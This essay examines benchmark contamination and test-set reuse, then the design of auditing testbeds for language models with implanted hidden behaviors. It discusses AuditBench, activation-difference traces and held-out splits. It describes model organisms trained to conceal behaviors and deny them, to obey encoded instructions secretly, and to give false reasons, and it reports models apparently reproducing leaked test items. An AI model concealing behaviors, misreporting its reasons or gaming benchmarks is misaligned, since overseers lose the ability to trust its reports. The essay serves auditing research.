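Even this split isn't quite random, because nearly half of the released digits come from 48 census employees with neat handwriting. The error of a nearest-neighbor classifier, which has very little to tune, also rose, from 2.95% to 3.19%. All the classifiers were tested on the same two sets of digits, so the increases in their error are closer to one piece of evidence than to a dozen. Overfitting may account for some of the increase, but at most a few tenths of a percentage point.

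Yadav and Bottou attribute the stable ranking to researchers comparing classifiers on the same cases. Suppose one classifier makes 200 errors on 10,000 digits and another makes 170, and they disagree on only 50 digits, of which the second gets 40 right. We can then conclude with 95% confidence that the second is better, even if this is one of 4,545 such comparisons. But after only 50 experiments, the margin of error on the first classifier's 2% error rate is half a percentage point, which is wider than the 0.3-point gap between the two. A reused test can therefore still rank classifiers reliably long after its scores have become unreliable.

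### Why reuse did so little harm

These replications found far less overfitting than the worst-case theory allows, as did the survey of Kaggle contests. Researchers have proposed several explanations, which could all be true.

One reason reusing a test set causes less overfitting than expected is that competing models are much alike. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) measured how often two of 66 ImageNet models were both right or both wrong about a picture. If their mistakes were independent, this would happen for 62% of pictures on average, but it happened for 85%. When two models nearly always agree in this way, a test set that overstates the accuracy of one tends to overstate the accuracy of the other, which the union bound ignores. For 50,000 pictures and a margin of 1 point, an exact version of the usual calculation covers about 257,000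 models fixed in advance, and accounting for similarity roughly quadruples that number.

Test sets are also harder to overfit when each question has more possible answers. The boosting attack described earlier works on yes-or-no labels, where a random guess is right half the time. With m categories, a random guess is right only one time in m, and an attacker learns less about the labels from its score. Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019), in *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse*, prove that an attacker with no prior knowledge needs at least about m times as many scores to achieve the same inflation. They then tried to overfit ImageNet deliberately. They started from a good model's predictions and focused on the images where its confidence was lowest and on its top few guesses for each. Their best attack gained about 3 points from 5,000 scores, which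 a researcher is unlikely to do by accident.

Finally, ordinary researchers don't use all the information in a score. *Natural Analysts in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Zrnic and Hardt, 2019) defines classes of analysts who make limited use of feedback, and proves guarantees for them that are weaker than those for tools fixed in advance but stronger than those for the worst case. This shows which habits would be safe, but it doesn't measure how researchers behave. Recht and colleagues suggest that the field may unintentionally follow something like the Ladder, since people mostly notice new records. They add that their experiments give little reason to prefer any one explanation.

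### Training on the test

These explanations all assume that information about the test escapes through scores. But language models are trained on text from across the internet, which may include the test questions and answers. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) distinguishes "benchmaxxing", in which developers optimize toward a benchmark without training on its test items, from "benchleaking", in which the items enter the training data. The bounds for reused tests don't protect against benchleaking, because a model can memorize the answers from its training data without any scores being released.

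Leaked answers can make even a very weak model look strong. *Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks* (2025) trained a small GPT-2, a 2019 model design, on nine test sets from the HELM Lite benchmark and held back another. The model could reach strong leaderboard scores without generalizing in any meaningful way.

The closest parallel to the ImageNet replication concerns GSM8k, a set of school arithmetic problems that OpenAI published in 2021. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, had people write 1,205 new problems without help from any language model. They matched the number of steps and the size of the answers to the original, and then checked the match in several ways:

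- People who saw four old problems and one new one picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, against 20% by chance.
- Under time pressure, people solved 4.4 new problems in 15 minutes on average, and 4.1 old ones.
- Two language models from before GSM8k's publication, or trained only on earlier data, did about equally well on both sets.

These checks make it unlikely that harder problems caused the drop in accuracy, which was as large as 8 percentage points for some models. Models in the Phi and Mistral families did worse on the new problems at almost every size, while the strongest models of the time, including GPT-4, Claude and Gemini, showed little or no drop. This difference suggests that the cause was how developers built particular models, whereas on ImageNet the accuracy of all models fell, which suggested that the cause was the pictures.

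Memorization explains only part of the drop in scores. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of the old test tended to have larger drops, but the rank correlation was only 0.36. One of the most overfitted models assigned the test text a fairly low probability, while the Llemma models had some GSM8k problems in their training data but their scores hardly dropped. Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers may also have collected training data similar to the benchmark, or used benchmark scores to choose which version of a model to release. Phi-2 dropped 6 points but still solved more than half of the new problems, so a model with an inflated score can still be capable.

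### Rebuilt tests in 2026

Leakage has become easier to document. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* tests base models, which are trained to continue text but not to act as assistants. Each model received a few solved examples and one test question, and could keep writing after it answered. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base then reproduced other questions and answers from the same test that were not in its input. Over many runs, it reproduced 96% of the programming problems in HumanEval with their reference solutions, including a misspelling of "example", while DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9%.

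The experimenters then marked every leaked item as wrong. ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6, taking it from first to last among four models, while DeepSeek's fell by only 1.5 points. The adjusted score is deliberately harsh, since ERNIE could presumably have solved some of the leaked problems anyway.

New tests don't stay uncontaminated for long either. DeepSWE, released in May 2026, has 113 programming tasks that, according to Epoch AI, its makers wrote from scratch to limit contamination. Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 39% of the tasks on the older SWE-Bench Pro and none on DeepSWE. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* takes this as a sign that some mid-tier models' scores on older, possibly contaminated tests were too high. But DeepSWE is also much harder for most models, so a model could score zero on it even if contamination hadn't raised its earlier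 scores.

By October another group had altered the requirements or starting code of 89 DeepSWE tasks to make a benchmark called MaxxBench. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* repeated the comparison with these tasks. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 75.8% on the originals and 62.5% on the altered versions, and Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 83.8% and 68.0%. Some of the drop may be because the altered tasks are harder, and ruling that out would take a check like Zhang and colleagues' use of older models. More direct evidence about Kimi comes from another benchmark, Terminal-Bench. While solving 63 of its tasks, the model stated rules from the hidden grading tests in nine cases, although neither its instructions nor its earlier tool outputs contained them, while its predecessor did so in one.

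A benchmark can also have the right tasks and a poor grader. *SWE-ABS* (2026) kept the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified but wrote stricter tests for about half of them to catch plausible but wrong solutions. The top five agents lost 14.6 points on average, and all of the top 30 changed rank. As on Kaggle, rank changes can exaggerate the disruption. The old and new rankings still had a correlation of 0.82, though the order was less stable than on ImageNet. The original tests correspond to a lenient judge in an auditing suite.

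### Picking the best of 27

Chatbot Arena, a popular leaderboard for language models, gets new test cases all the time, so developers can't memorize them in advance. Visitors type in any request they like, see two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into a rating for each model.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that a few companies could test many versions of a model privately on Chatbot Arena and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 versions in the month before it released Llama 4. Many of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose own models compete on the site, and they used private testing to submit the same model twice under different names. One copy was rated 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models ranked between them. These ratings have margins of about 20 points, so the difference is noise, but a company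 that can discard the lower rating benefits from chance. Two different versions of a larger model were rated 1059 and 1097.

Choosing the better of two identical copies inflates only S. Choosing among different versions can also favor whatever Arena's visitors like, and that advantage persists with new visitors. Singh and colleagues demonstrated a stronger form of this by training models on Arena conversations. As the share of such data increased from zero to 70%, the win rate on ArenaHard, a test made from Arena requests, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, while performance on other tasks improved little. In the terms used earlier, R rose much more than P. New cases from the same source can't reveal this kind of tuning.

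### Do the same conditions hold for auditing suites?

The reassuring results come from ImageNet, CIFAR-10 and MNIST, and they depend on conditions that an auditing suite may not meet.

| Condition | ImageNet and MNIST | AuditBench |
|---|---|---|
| Number of cases | 50,000 and 10,000 | 56 models with 14 behaviors |
| Similarity of what is compared | ImageNet models agree on 85% of pictures | Probably high between versions of a tool, lower between kinds of tool |
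| Choice of cases | Selected from a large pool by a known procedure | Researchers picked the behaviors |
| What developers usually learn from a test | An accuracy figure | Full transcripts, read with the answer in hand |

The most obvious difference is the number of cases. Suppose someone ran an old tool on a second suite of 56 models. If the models are independent and results vary between them with a standard deviation of 0.4, chance alone could move the score by about 15 points between the two suites. With 14 independent cases, it could move the score by about 30 points. Chance could therefore explain a drop as large as the 12 points on ImageNet or the 8 points on the arithmetic problems.

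Comparing tools on the same models helps, as it did for MNIST, but a small number of models limits this too. If two tools disagree on 20 independent models, Yadav and Bottou's rule requires one tool to win on at least 14 for a single comparison to be convincing at 95% confidence, or at least 17 if it is one of 50 comparisons. On a suite of 56 models, 17 wins and three losses would be a gain of 25 percentage points.

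Successive versions of one tool are probably similar, since fifty edits to the same prompt will mostly succeed and fail on the same models. Different kinds of tool can be less similar. In AuditBench, white-box tools raised the agent's average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on models trained on documents and then fine-tuned with SFT not to confess, but made little difference on models trained on transcripts. Sheshadri and colleagues publish the results for each tool on each model, so anyone could calculate how much the tools agree, as Mania and colleagues did for image classifiers.

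Rebuilding a test suite could change the ranking of auditing tools even if nobody had tuned any of them to the old one. Harder pictures lowered the accuracy of all the ImageNet models by about the same amount, presumably in part because the models were so similar. A prompting method and a sparse autoencoder are much less alike, so a change in how the suite is built might not affect them equally.

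Of the assumptions behind the formulas for reused tests, random sampling most clearly fails for hidden behaviors. ImageNet's creators had a pool of photographs and a procedure that others could repeat, but there is no pool of hidden behaviors from which Sheshadri and colleagues could have drawn their 14. If a tool did worse on a second suite, its developers could reply that the new behaviors were harder, and it would be difficult to prove them wrong. Recht and colleagues accidentally produced a harder test even though they had a documented procedure.

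Developers of auditing tools also receive much richer feedback. Sheshadri and colleagues refined their tools with quick checks in which a language model was told the true behavior and judged whether a tool's output gave useful evidence of it. They limited this work to six behaviors and to models trained with SFT not to confess, so the behaviors of 32 of the 56 models were not directly used in it. Later developers don't have to follow these limits and can study the transcripts of every failed audit, a much heavier use of feedback than Zrnic and Hardt have in mind.

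The large number of possible hidden behaviors gives weak protection here too. AuditBench's list of 14 behaviors may already have leaked into the investigator agent's training data, much as Terminal-Bench's hidden rules appear to have leaked into Kimi's.

Results from rebuilt benchmarks therefore give some support to comparisons between close variants of one auditing tool on the same models, provided the difference is large. They give no reason to trust the absolute scores, or to expect different kinds of tool to keep their ranking when the recipe for building the testbed changes. Caution about how benchmarks are built also applies to auditing testbeds. On ImageNet, a choice that looked like a detail of data cleaning changed accuracy more than ten years of tuning appears to have.

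## Traces of how the test models were made

The recipe for constructing test models is an auditing suite's counterpart to choosing the pictures. Several groups have measured its effect directly by implanting the same behavior in different ways and running the same tools on the resulting models. Their experiments bear on R − P, the part of a score's error that can't be found by testing on new models made with the old recipes.

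### Traces in unrelated text

Julian Minder and colleagues gave the first detailed account of such traces in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*. While a language model processes text, each of its layers represents every token as a long list of numbers, called activations. The researchers ran a fine-tuned model and the original model on the same 10,000 samples of random web text. At each of the first five tokens, they took the activations from the middle layer and averaged the difference between the two models:

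δⱼ = average over all samples of (fine-tuned activation at token j − original activation at token j)

If fine-tuning on cake recipes changed only how a model handles cakes, this average should contain little of interest, since hardly any of the web text concerns cakes. In practice it often gave away the training topic. Minder and colleagues read it in two main ways:

- Patchscope: they gave the model a prompt that merely repeats words ("man → man", "hello → hello"), replaced the activations at the last token with δⱼ, and looked at which words the model predicted next.
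- Steering: they added δⱼ to the model's activations while it answered ordinary requests.

Patchscope produced "Culinary" and "masterful" for a model that had learned false facts about baking from synthetic documents. Another model, which had learned to give risky financial advice, recommended high-growth stocks when the researchers steered it and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist. Between 20% and 80% of the top 20 Patchscope words at the most revealing token were relevant to the training data, depending on the model.

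The study covered 33 model organisms, built on seven models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. An investigator agent tried to work out what each organism had learned, and a judge graded its answer from 1 to 5. A grade of 2 generally meant the agent had found the broad topic or something close to it, and higher grades required specifics.

| What the agent could use | Grade of 2 or more | Grade of 4 or more |
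|---|---|---|
| Up to 50 prompts to both models | 39% | 1% |
| Activation differences, no prompts | 82% | 24% |
| Activation differences, up to 5 prompts | 91% | 30% |

Using other judges made little difference. Minder and colleagues treat the gap between 91% and 39% mainly as a warning about the test models, although it would look like a breakthrough in auditing on a leaderboard. They suspect overfitting. When every training text shares a topic, a model can predict those texts better by representing that topic for every input.

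To test this, they replaced the fine-tuned model's activations with the original model's, but only along the direction of δⱼ. If the constant signal helps predictions on the training texts and hurts them on other text, removing it should have the opposite effects. Predictions on the training texts got worse for all three models they tried. Predictions on other text improved for two of the three, but the result for Gemma 3 1B was unclear because almost any such replacement disrupted that model.

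The trace is also detectable within a much larger change. Minder and colleagues also compared the fine-tuned models with versions from before chat training, so the difference included everything the models had learned in becoming assistants. The agent did about as well as it had in the earlier comparison. Traces can also be read without access to activations. *Diff Mining* compares the two models' next-word predictions and finds words that fine-tuning made more or less likely, even on text unrelated to the training data.

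### AuditBench, recipe by recipe

AuditBench uses each of its four training recipes for every behavior, so a difference between recipes can't come from a different mix of behaviors. Sheshadri and colleagues report a success rate, averaged across tools, of 51.3% on the easiest recipe (documents, then SFT against confession) and 22.2% on the hardest (transcripts, then KTO). This 29-point gap is larger than the 22.5-point gap between the default agent and the best tool.

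| Recipe | White-box tools compared with the default agent | Scaffolded text completion |
|---|---|---|
| Documents, then SFT | 6.7 points better | 86.6% success |
| Documents, then KTO | 3.5 points worse | 82.6% success |
| Transcripts, then SFT | Within 1 point | Modest gain |
| Transcripts, then KTO | 3.8 points worse | At most 2.1 points better |

(The white-box column averages five tools.) If the suite had used only the first recipe, white-box tools would have looked worth using. With only the last recipe, most tools would have looked useless, because 9 of the 12 scored below the agent with no extra tool.

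Text completion probably does well on the document-trained models because they learned their behavior from raw text. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* found a similar difference with a white-box tool that keeps only the dominant direction of the change in a model's weights. The tool clearly beat earlier methods on the document-trained models but scored near the baseline on those trained on transcripts.

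Some successes carry over between training methods. For the model that gives Anthropic staff only positive feedback, scaffolded user persona sampling exposed the behavior in 15 of 16 runs on the document-trained version and 14 of 16 on the transcript-trained version, both after SFT. The white-box tools didn't help with this behavior.

One reason not to attribute the whole difference between recipes to traces is that Sheshadri and colleagues adjusted their tools only on models that had gone through SFT, so a tool may do badly on KTO models partly because nobody tuned it on them. The lack of tuning can't be the full explanation, since the adjustment set also included transcript-trained models, and white-box tools didn't help on those either.

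The other is that the recipes may implant a behavior at different strengths, since AuditBench didn't match them for strength. A model that rarely shows its behavior is harder to audit, even if its training left no artifacts.

### The same behavior at the same strength

Szablewski and colleagues designed their comparison of seven training methods to rule out this second explanation. They trained models to believe eight false facts about baking cakes, to prefer Italian dishes whenever food comes up, or to mention submarines in military discussions. They implanted each of these three behaviors in OLMo 2 1B, a small model whose developers have published all its training data, and in Google's Gemma 3 1B.

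Six of the seven training methods add the behavior to a finished model. They use transcripts, synthetic documents or DPO, each with and without an equal amount of unrelated data. For the seventh, called integrated training, the researchers altered part of the preference data from OLMo's original training and then repeated that stage of training. The model therefore learned the behavior along with everything else in that stage, as it might learn an accidental fault.

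The researchers adjusted the learning rate and the amount of data to match the methods in strength. On prompts that should trigger the behavior, nearly all the models showed it at a rate within 6 percentage points of the integrated version's. On other prompts, the behavior appeared only 0.14% of the time on average. The researchers also had a language model look for the behavior in ordinary output. They left the document-trained submarine models out of the main results because the OLMo versions' output revealed too much about the behavior.

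This produced 61 models, which were tested with activation oracles, steering, the logit lens and the Jacobian lens (a version of the logit lens that corrects for changes in a model's representations between layers). Scores still varied widely with the training method, and the ranking of the methods often changed with the behavior or the base model. For example, the rankings for OLMo and Gemma were similar for Italian food but substantially different for cake baking.

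When Szablewski and colleagues retrained the submarine models on synthetic data instead of data adapted from existing datasets, the behavior appeared as often as before but was generally harder to read.

Differences this erratic could be noise from individual training runs. To check, the researchers trained the OLMo cake-baking models two more times with the data in a different order, and the scores barely changed. This is good evidence against noise, although the tools could extract little information from these models, so the scores had less room to vary. The researchers didn't have the resources to repeat the check on the other behaviors.

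The largest effect came from using each model organism as a teacher, which generated conversations for training a clean student model. The student always had the other base model (Gemma for an OLMo teacher, and vice versa). Activation oracles identified the behavior 16.3% of the time in the students, compared with 41.1% in models trained directly, even though the students showed the behavior about as often as their teachers.

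| How the teacher learned the behavior | Success of activation oracles on its students |
|---|---|
| Transcripts | 28.9% |
| Synthetic documents | 21.7% |
| DPO | 5.6% |

Szablewski and colleagues suggest that the original training data is stylistically odd and that the tools are partly detecting this oddness. A student learns only from its teacher's ordinary replies, so it would pick up the behavior without the odd style. They haven't tested this explanation, but it would fit the size of the drop.

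How much the training method affects a tool's score also depends on whether the tool can compare the fine-tuned model with its original. Activation oracles' scores on the Italian-food models varied greatly with the training method when the oracles read the difference between the two models' activations, but were about the same for every method when they read only the fine-tuned model's activations. However, tools without the comparison generally did worse, so leaving it out to get a more trustworthy score would usually mean using a weaker tool.

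### Whether unrelated data hides the trace

If the trace comes from training on a single topic, adding other topics should weaken it. Minder and colleagues mixed varying amounts of ordinary web text into a fixed set of 40,000 synthetic documents. Adding a tenth as much web text as synthetic documents weakened the trace substantially. With equal amounts of each, no agent averaged a grade above 2 on any of the models.

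The mixture also weakened the models' belief in the false facts. This trade-off was worst for Llama 3.2 1B and much milder for the other two models. Training on fewer documents weakened both the trace and the belief. Blocking the model from using the direction of δⱼ during training left most of the trace in place, and updating all the model's weights instead of a small add-on made the trace slightly stronger.

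Szablewski and colleagues got a different result. In eight comparisons on OLMo models, mixing in an equal amount of unrelated data made activation oracles substantially less successful in two, substantially more successful in two, and made little difference in four. For the students, mixing in unrelated data lowered success by 17.4 points on average when the teacher had learned from transcripts and raised it by 9.8 when the teacher had learned from documents.

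Part of the disagreement may come from the strength of the behavior. Szablewski and colleagues held it constant, but in the earlier experiment it fell as the share of web text rose, and a weaker belief probably leaves a weaker trace. This can't explain all of the disagreement, because two of the earlier models lost most of their trace while keeping most of their belief.

The tools also differ. The mixed results come from activation oracles. In the logit-lens comparisons that showed differences larger than the noise, mixing tended to make models harder to read, as Minder and colleagues would predict. Mixing may remove the constant shift toward the training topic but leave other signals that an activation oracle can use. Szablewski and colleagues also later found that much of their unrelated chat data consisted of duplicates, so it was less varied than they had intended.

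Mixing in unrelated data can also add a trace. Wang and colleagues trained models to give biased answers to medical questions, with and without general chat data. They had a judge try to tell each fine-tuned model's step-by-step reasoning from the original model's. Chat data made this easier in all six comparisons. With one chat dataset, 11.1% of the reasoning came as bullet lists, compared with 1.5% for the original model, apparently because the dataset contained so many of them. Mixing had little to remove in this case, because the models trained without chat data already had almost no readable trace in their activations.

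### When the recipe teaches a model to explain itself

Black-box tools depend on the recipe too. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, trained 720 copies of a small Gemma model to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, by a hidden rule. Each case lists ten attributes, of which the rule uses between one and four. The models came in three versions:

- The first learned only the decisions.
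- The second learned to add the true reason after each decision.
- The third learned to add a false reason that cites attributes the rule ignores.

An investigator agent saw ten decisions, along with the output of one tool, and had to predict the model's decisions on other cases.

| What the agent had besides the ten decisions | No reasons | True reasons | False reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
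| Prefilling with the decision and "because" | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Relevance patching | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Logit lens | 74.6% | 72.8% | 75.5% |
| Sparse autoencoders | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |

Prefilling was the best of the five methods by a small margin when the training recipe included true reasons, and the worst when it included false ones. All three versions apply the same kinds of rule to the same kinds of case, so the difference comes from a few words of training text after each decision. If a suite's recipe trains its models to explain themselves truthfully, a tool that asks for explanations will score very well, but that score will be little evidence of how the tool performs on models that mislead.

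Relevance patching, which estimates how much each part of the input influenced the output, gained 4 to 6 points in every version. Zhong and colleagues investigated why it helped when other white-box tools didn't. Whether the hidden rule used an attribute accounted for more than half of the variation in relevance patching's attribute scores. The logit lens's scores depended mostly on which attribute was being scored, regardless of the rule. This comparison is a more informative test of an auditing tool than accuracy alone because it distinguishes tools that detect the implanted rule from those that detect the subject matter.

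Zhong and colleagues also let an AI agent spend about 25 hours trying to improve the auditing method. It ran 78 experiments, scoring each on car-purchase models that gave no reasons. The final method beat relevance patching by 2.0 points on those models, by 1.4 on models that made other kinds of decisions, and by 0.8 on models that gave false reasons. Tuning to a testbed would make gains shrink like this as the models become less familiar, but all three gains are small enough to be chance.

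### Damaged test models

Traces make a tool look better than it is. Rough training can have the opposite effect, because it can damage the model that the tool has to read. Wang and colleagues therefore argue that checking how often a model organism shows its behavior isn't enough. They also compare each one with the original model in four other respects:

- General knowledge, measured by accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test that covers many subjects.
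- Chat quality, measured by a judge's scores on MT-Bench, a set of conversation tasks.
- Naturalness of reasoning, measured by how often a judge can tell the two models' reasoning apart on school arithmetic problems.
- Naturalness of activations, measured by how many of the words that Patchscope reads from the activation difference are relevant to the implanted behavior.

They convert each result to a scale on which 1 means that the model organism can't be told from the original.

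The models in *Pando* that learned only decisions do poorly on these measures. Across a sample of 80, their chat quality was about 86% of the original model's, and the naturalness of their reasoning was 47%. When asked to explain a decision, one of them gave no reasons.

Wang and colleagues retrained all 80 models on the same rules with DPO, which restored much of the knowledge and chat quality they had lost, and then ran nine tools on both versions. The logit lens tended to improve most on the models that had recovered most. Its low score in *Pando* may therefore be partly due to damage to the models.

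The small models from Szablewski and colleagues have both kinds of problem. Cake-baking models trained on documents carry a clear trace in their activations, with a naturalness score of only 75–78%, which helps tools that look for such traces. Other models in the suite are damaged. In one pair of cake-baking models, both show the implanted behavior about 71% of the time, but one lapses into repetition in ordinary conversation. The logit lens found relevant words more often in the intact model. Matching the two models only on how often they show the behavior would give a developer no reason to expect this difference.

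Wang and colleagues audited 163 versions of Llama 3.1 8B with a planted bias about patients' race, gender or age, and found no consistent relationship between how damaged a model was and how easy it was to read. Developers could have used such a relationship to correct for damage. For the race bias, the Jacobian lens revealed more in models that had kept more medical knowledge (a rank correlation of 0.49). For the gender bias, it revealed less in models with better chat quality (−0.40). Other differences between the training runs could have produced these correlations.

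### Behaviors that an audit erases

Some auditing methods retrain the target model, for instance by teaching it to admit mistakes and then asking whether it is hiding anything. This retraining can remove the behavior the auditor is looking for. Researchers tried it on a version of Llama 3.3 70B that they had trained to obey encoded instructions in the user's message and to deny doing so. Before honesty training, the model obeyed 81% of the time and confessed less than 1% of the time. Afterward, it confessed 59% of the time but obeyed only 8% of the time, so the confession rate alone would make the method look more successful than it was.

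After the honesty training, most of the model's confessions were about something it no longer did. It also confessed in 28% of the cases where the message contained no encoded instruction. Training on 500 examples of ordinary chat removed the behavior just as thoroughly, so the emphasis on honesty didn't cause the loss. A model that had learned from synthetic documents to flatter users did so in 22 of 25 answers before the honesty training and in none afterward.

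A judge that counts confessions would overrate such a method, while one that requires the behavior to be present would find almost nothing to score. Neither result would predict how the method works on a real fault. A fault acquired over long and varied training may be harder to erase than one added briefly at the end. One model provides limited evidence for this. It had learned to replace a true belief with a false one instead of learning something entirely new, and it still expressed the false belief 29% of the time after ordinary chat training, down from 77%.

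### Whether real faults leave traces too

A developer whose tool relies on traces can reply that real faults also come from training and so may leave traces too. If they do, reading traces is a legitimate way to audit, and a high score on document-trained models is encouraging.

The most direct evidence comes from Minder and colleagues' study of broader kinds of training. They compared three chat models with the same models before chat training and found no clear trace, except possibly a handful of Chinese phrases such as "on this basis", which may mean nothing. They could have missed something because they had to use a public dataset in place of the real training data. They were also looking for a trace of chat training as a whole, and an unwanted habit that a model picked up during that training might leave a separate trace.

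Minder and colleagues tested three models that other researchers had adapted to biomedical, food and satellite images, using fairly varied data. The training left only a faint trace, but an agent that saw only the activation differences still described the training better than an agent with 50 prompts. This advantage disappeared when the first agent could also send five prompts, apparently because the conversation distracted it from what it had noticed in the activation differences.

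Integrated training is a different test because the unwanted behavior is mixed into ordinary data. Szablewski and colleagues report that activation oracles identified the behavior 10.8% of the time on average, about a quarter of the rate for all the directly trained models. False hits were very rare, so some trace evidently remains. The researchers expect behaviors introduced even earlier in training to be harder to detect, but they haven't tested this.

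The reply is therefore reasonable for a model that a company has fine-tuned on narrow data, which is common enough. An auditor who also has the original model could expect a trace-reading tool to be useful, though perhaps less so than its score suggests. The evidence points to much weaker traces for faults that emerge from a developer's main training, and scores on document-trained models are a poor guide to how well a tool would detect those faults. None of these experiments involved an accidental fault, so it is still unknown how faint its trace would be.

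## Designing held-out testbeds

Developers can freely adjust an auditing tool on one set of models if someone then tests the finished tool on models not used to develop it. The differences between the new models and the old ones determine what this second test can reveal. Testing on new behaviors made with the old recipes would expose a tool tuned to particular behaviors, but not one that relies on traces of the recipes.

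### What to hold out

A new suite can change the behaviors, the recipe or the team that builds the models. The base model is part of the recipe, but it is worth testing separately because many white-box tools work on only one base model. For instance, AuditBench uses sparse autoencoders that a company trained for Llama 3.3 70B.

| What is new | What a lower score may reveal | What else could lower the score |
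|---|---|---|
| Behaviors | Adaptive overfitting or leaked answers (S − R) | Harder behaviors |
| Training data or method | Reliance on traces of the old recipe (part of R − P) | A weaker behavior or a damaged model |
| Base model | Reliance on one base model (part of R − P) | A tool that nobody has adapted to the new model |
| Everything, because another team built the models | Both kinds of error | Any of the above |

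Reusing the old behaviors with a new recipe makes the recipes easy to compare, since each behavior appears under both. But this test would not detect leaked answers.

A suite from another team is the most demanding test, and its results are the hardest to interpret. When Sheshadri and colleagues rebuilt the hidden-objective model, they changed the base model, replaced reinforcement learning with DPO and left out a tag that had preceded each training document. Two prompting methods that had worked on the original model failed on the new one. The researchers narrowed down the cause by testing the model after each stage of training. Both methods worked until the last stage, which trained the model not to confess. The original model had also been through such training, so the likely cause is a difference in how the new version did it. Saving a copy of the model after every stage is an easy way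 to make these tests possible.

Models built by different teams aren't necessarily independent. For *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026), another group trained new models with AuditBench's two-stage method, using AuditBench's synthetic documents for four behaviors. Any artifact in those documents would probably appear in the new models too. To test transfer properly, the second team would have to choose its own behaviors and generate its own data.

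### AuditBench's own split

Sheshadri and colleagues set aside six behaviors for developing their tools: concern for animal welfare, deference to users, defending inanimate objects, secret loyalty to Russia, skepticism about AI regulation and invented citations. They implanted each behavior in both ways but used only one kind of training against confession, SFT, which gave 12 development models. This divides the suite into four groups.

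| | SFT against confession | KTO against confession |
|---|---|---|
| Six development behaviors | 12 models, used to develop the tools | 12 models with old behaviors and a new recipe |
| Eight other behaviors | 16 models with new behaviors and an old recipe | 16 models with new behaviors and a new recipe |

The 16 models in the last group could provide a held-out score, but the published averages cover all 56 models. For example, the deference results combine 64 runs, with 16 on each of four versions, and two of those versions are development models.

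One of the paper's two case studies also uses a development model. On a document-trained model skeptical of AI regulation, sparse autoencoders raised the agent's success from 1 of 16 runs to 8. Sheshadri and colleagues had chosen the tool's filter settings on 12 models, including this one. The other case study, in which user persona sampling exposed the favoritism toward Anthropic staff, concerns a behavior outside the development set, so it is better evidence that a tool transfers.

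The two groups of behaviors also differ in difficulty. Three of the eight behaviors outside the development set (flattery, self-promotion and encouraging emotional attachment) show up in ordinary conversation, and the default agent finds them reliably. A tool could therefore score higher on these eight than on the development set even if its developers had overfitted it to that set. Builders of a new suite can reduce this problem by writing all the behaviors first and then randomly choosing which ones go into the development set.

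Finally, the "new recipe" is only partly new. The KTO models have the same base model, fictional identity (PRISM-4) and first stage of training as the SFT models, so a tool that depends on traces of the synthetic documents would do well on both.

### How many behaviors a suite needs

AuditBench's effective number of cases is between 14 and 56, depending on how similar a tool's results are on different versions of the same behavior.

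Let m be the number of versions of each behavior, σ² the variance of a tool's success rate between models, and ρ the correlation between its success rates on two versions of the same behavior. The average over the m versions then has variance

(1/m²) × ( mσ² + m(m − 1)ρσ² ) = (σ²/m) × ( 1 + (m − 1)ρ )

If the versions were independent, the variance would be σ²/m. The extra factor, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, is the design effect. The effective number of cases is the number of models divided by this factor. For AuditBench, m is 4.

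| ρ | Design effect | What 56 models are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 56 |
| 0.2 | 1.6 | 35 |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 22 |
| 0.8 | 3.4 | 16 |
| 1 | 4 | 14 |

Anyone could estimate ρ from AuditBench's published results for each model, and it probably differs between tools. Scaffolded text completion does much better on document-trained models than on the others, which lowers its ρ and makes the suite look larger. But the suite contains only four recipes, so this does little to predict how the tool would do on a fifth.

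Suppose a group can train 60 models. It could implant 15 behaviors with four recipes each. If ρ is 0.5 and success rates vary between models with a standard deviation of 0.4, these models give only as much information about a tool's average score as 24 independent cases, and the typical error of that score is about 8 points. If the group instead implanted 60 behaviors and picked one of the four recipes at random for each, the typical error would fall to about 5 points. The second design is better for estimating a tool's average score on new behaviors, but the first is better for comparing recipes.

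More runs per model are a poor substitute for more behaviors. With the same standard deviation of 0.4, cutting AuditBench's 16 runs per model to four would increase the error of the average by at most 14%. The freed runs could be used to test each tool on more models, though someone would still have to train those models.

Now suppose someone wants to know whether a tool does worse on AuditBench's eight other behaviors than on the six development behaviors. If its success rate varies between behaviors with a standard deviation of 0.4, the standard error of the difference is

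0.4 × √(1/6 + 1/8) ≈ 0.22

or 22 points. Even a drop of 40 points would not be significant at the usual 95% level. Averaging over the four versions of each behavior helps somewhat. If 0.4 is the standard deviation between models and ρ is 0.5, the standard deviation between behaviors is 0.32 and the standard error is 17 points.

The number of behaviors needed in each group, for an 80% chance of detecting a true drop of 20 points, is

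2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.4² / 0.2² ≈ 63

Here 1.96 corresponds to the 95% level and 0.84 to the 80% chance. Two groups of 63 make 126 behaviors, nine times as many as AuditBench has. Detecting a drop of 10 points would take about 250 behaviors in each group.

### Comparing results on the same behaviors

Some behaviors are hard for every tool, which accounts for much of this variation. When two tools face the same behaviors, the shared difficulty cancels out. If their success rates have a correlation of r across behaviors, the difference between them has a variance of 2σ²(1 − r) per behavior. The next table gives the number of behaviors needed for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 20 points. (Very small groups need one or two more.)

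| Comparison | r = 0.5 | r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Two tools on the same behaviors | 32 | 13 |
| One tool on the same behaviors, with an old and a new recipe | 32 | 13 |
| A tool's gain over the default agent, on old and on new behaviors | 63 in each group | 26 in each group |

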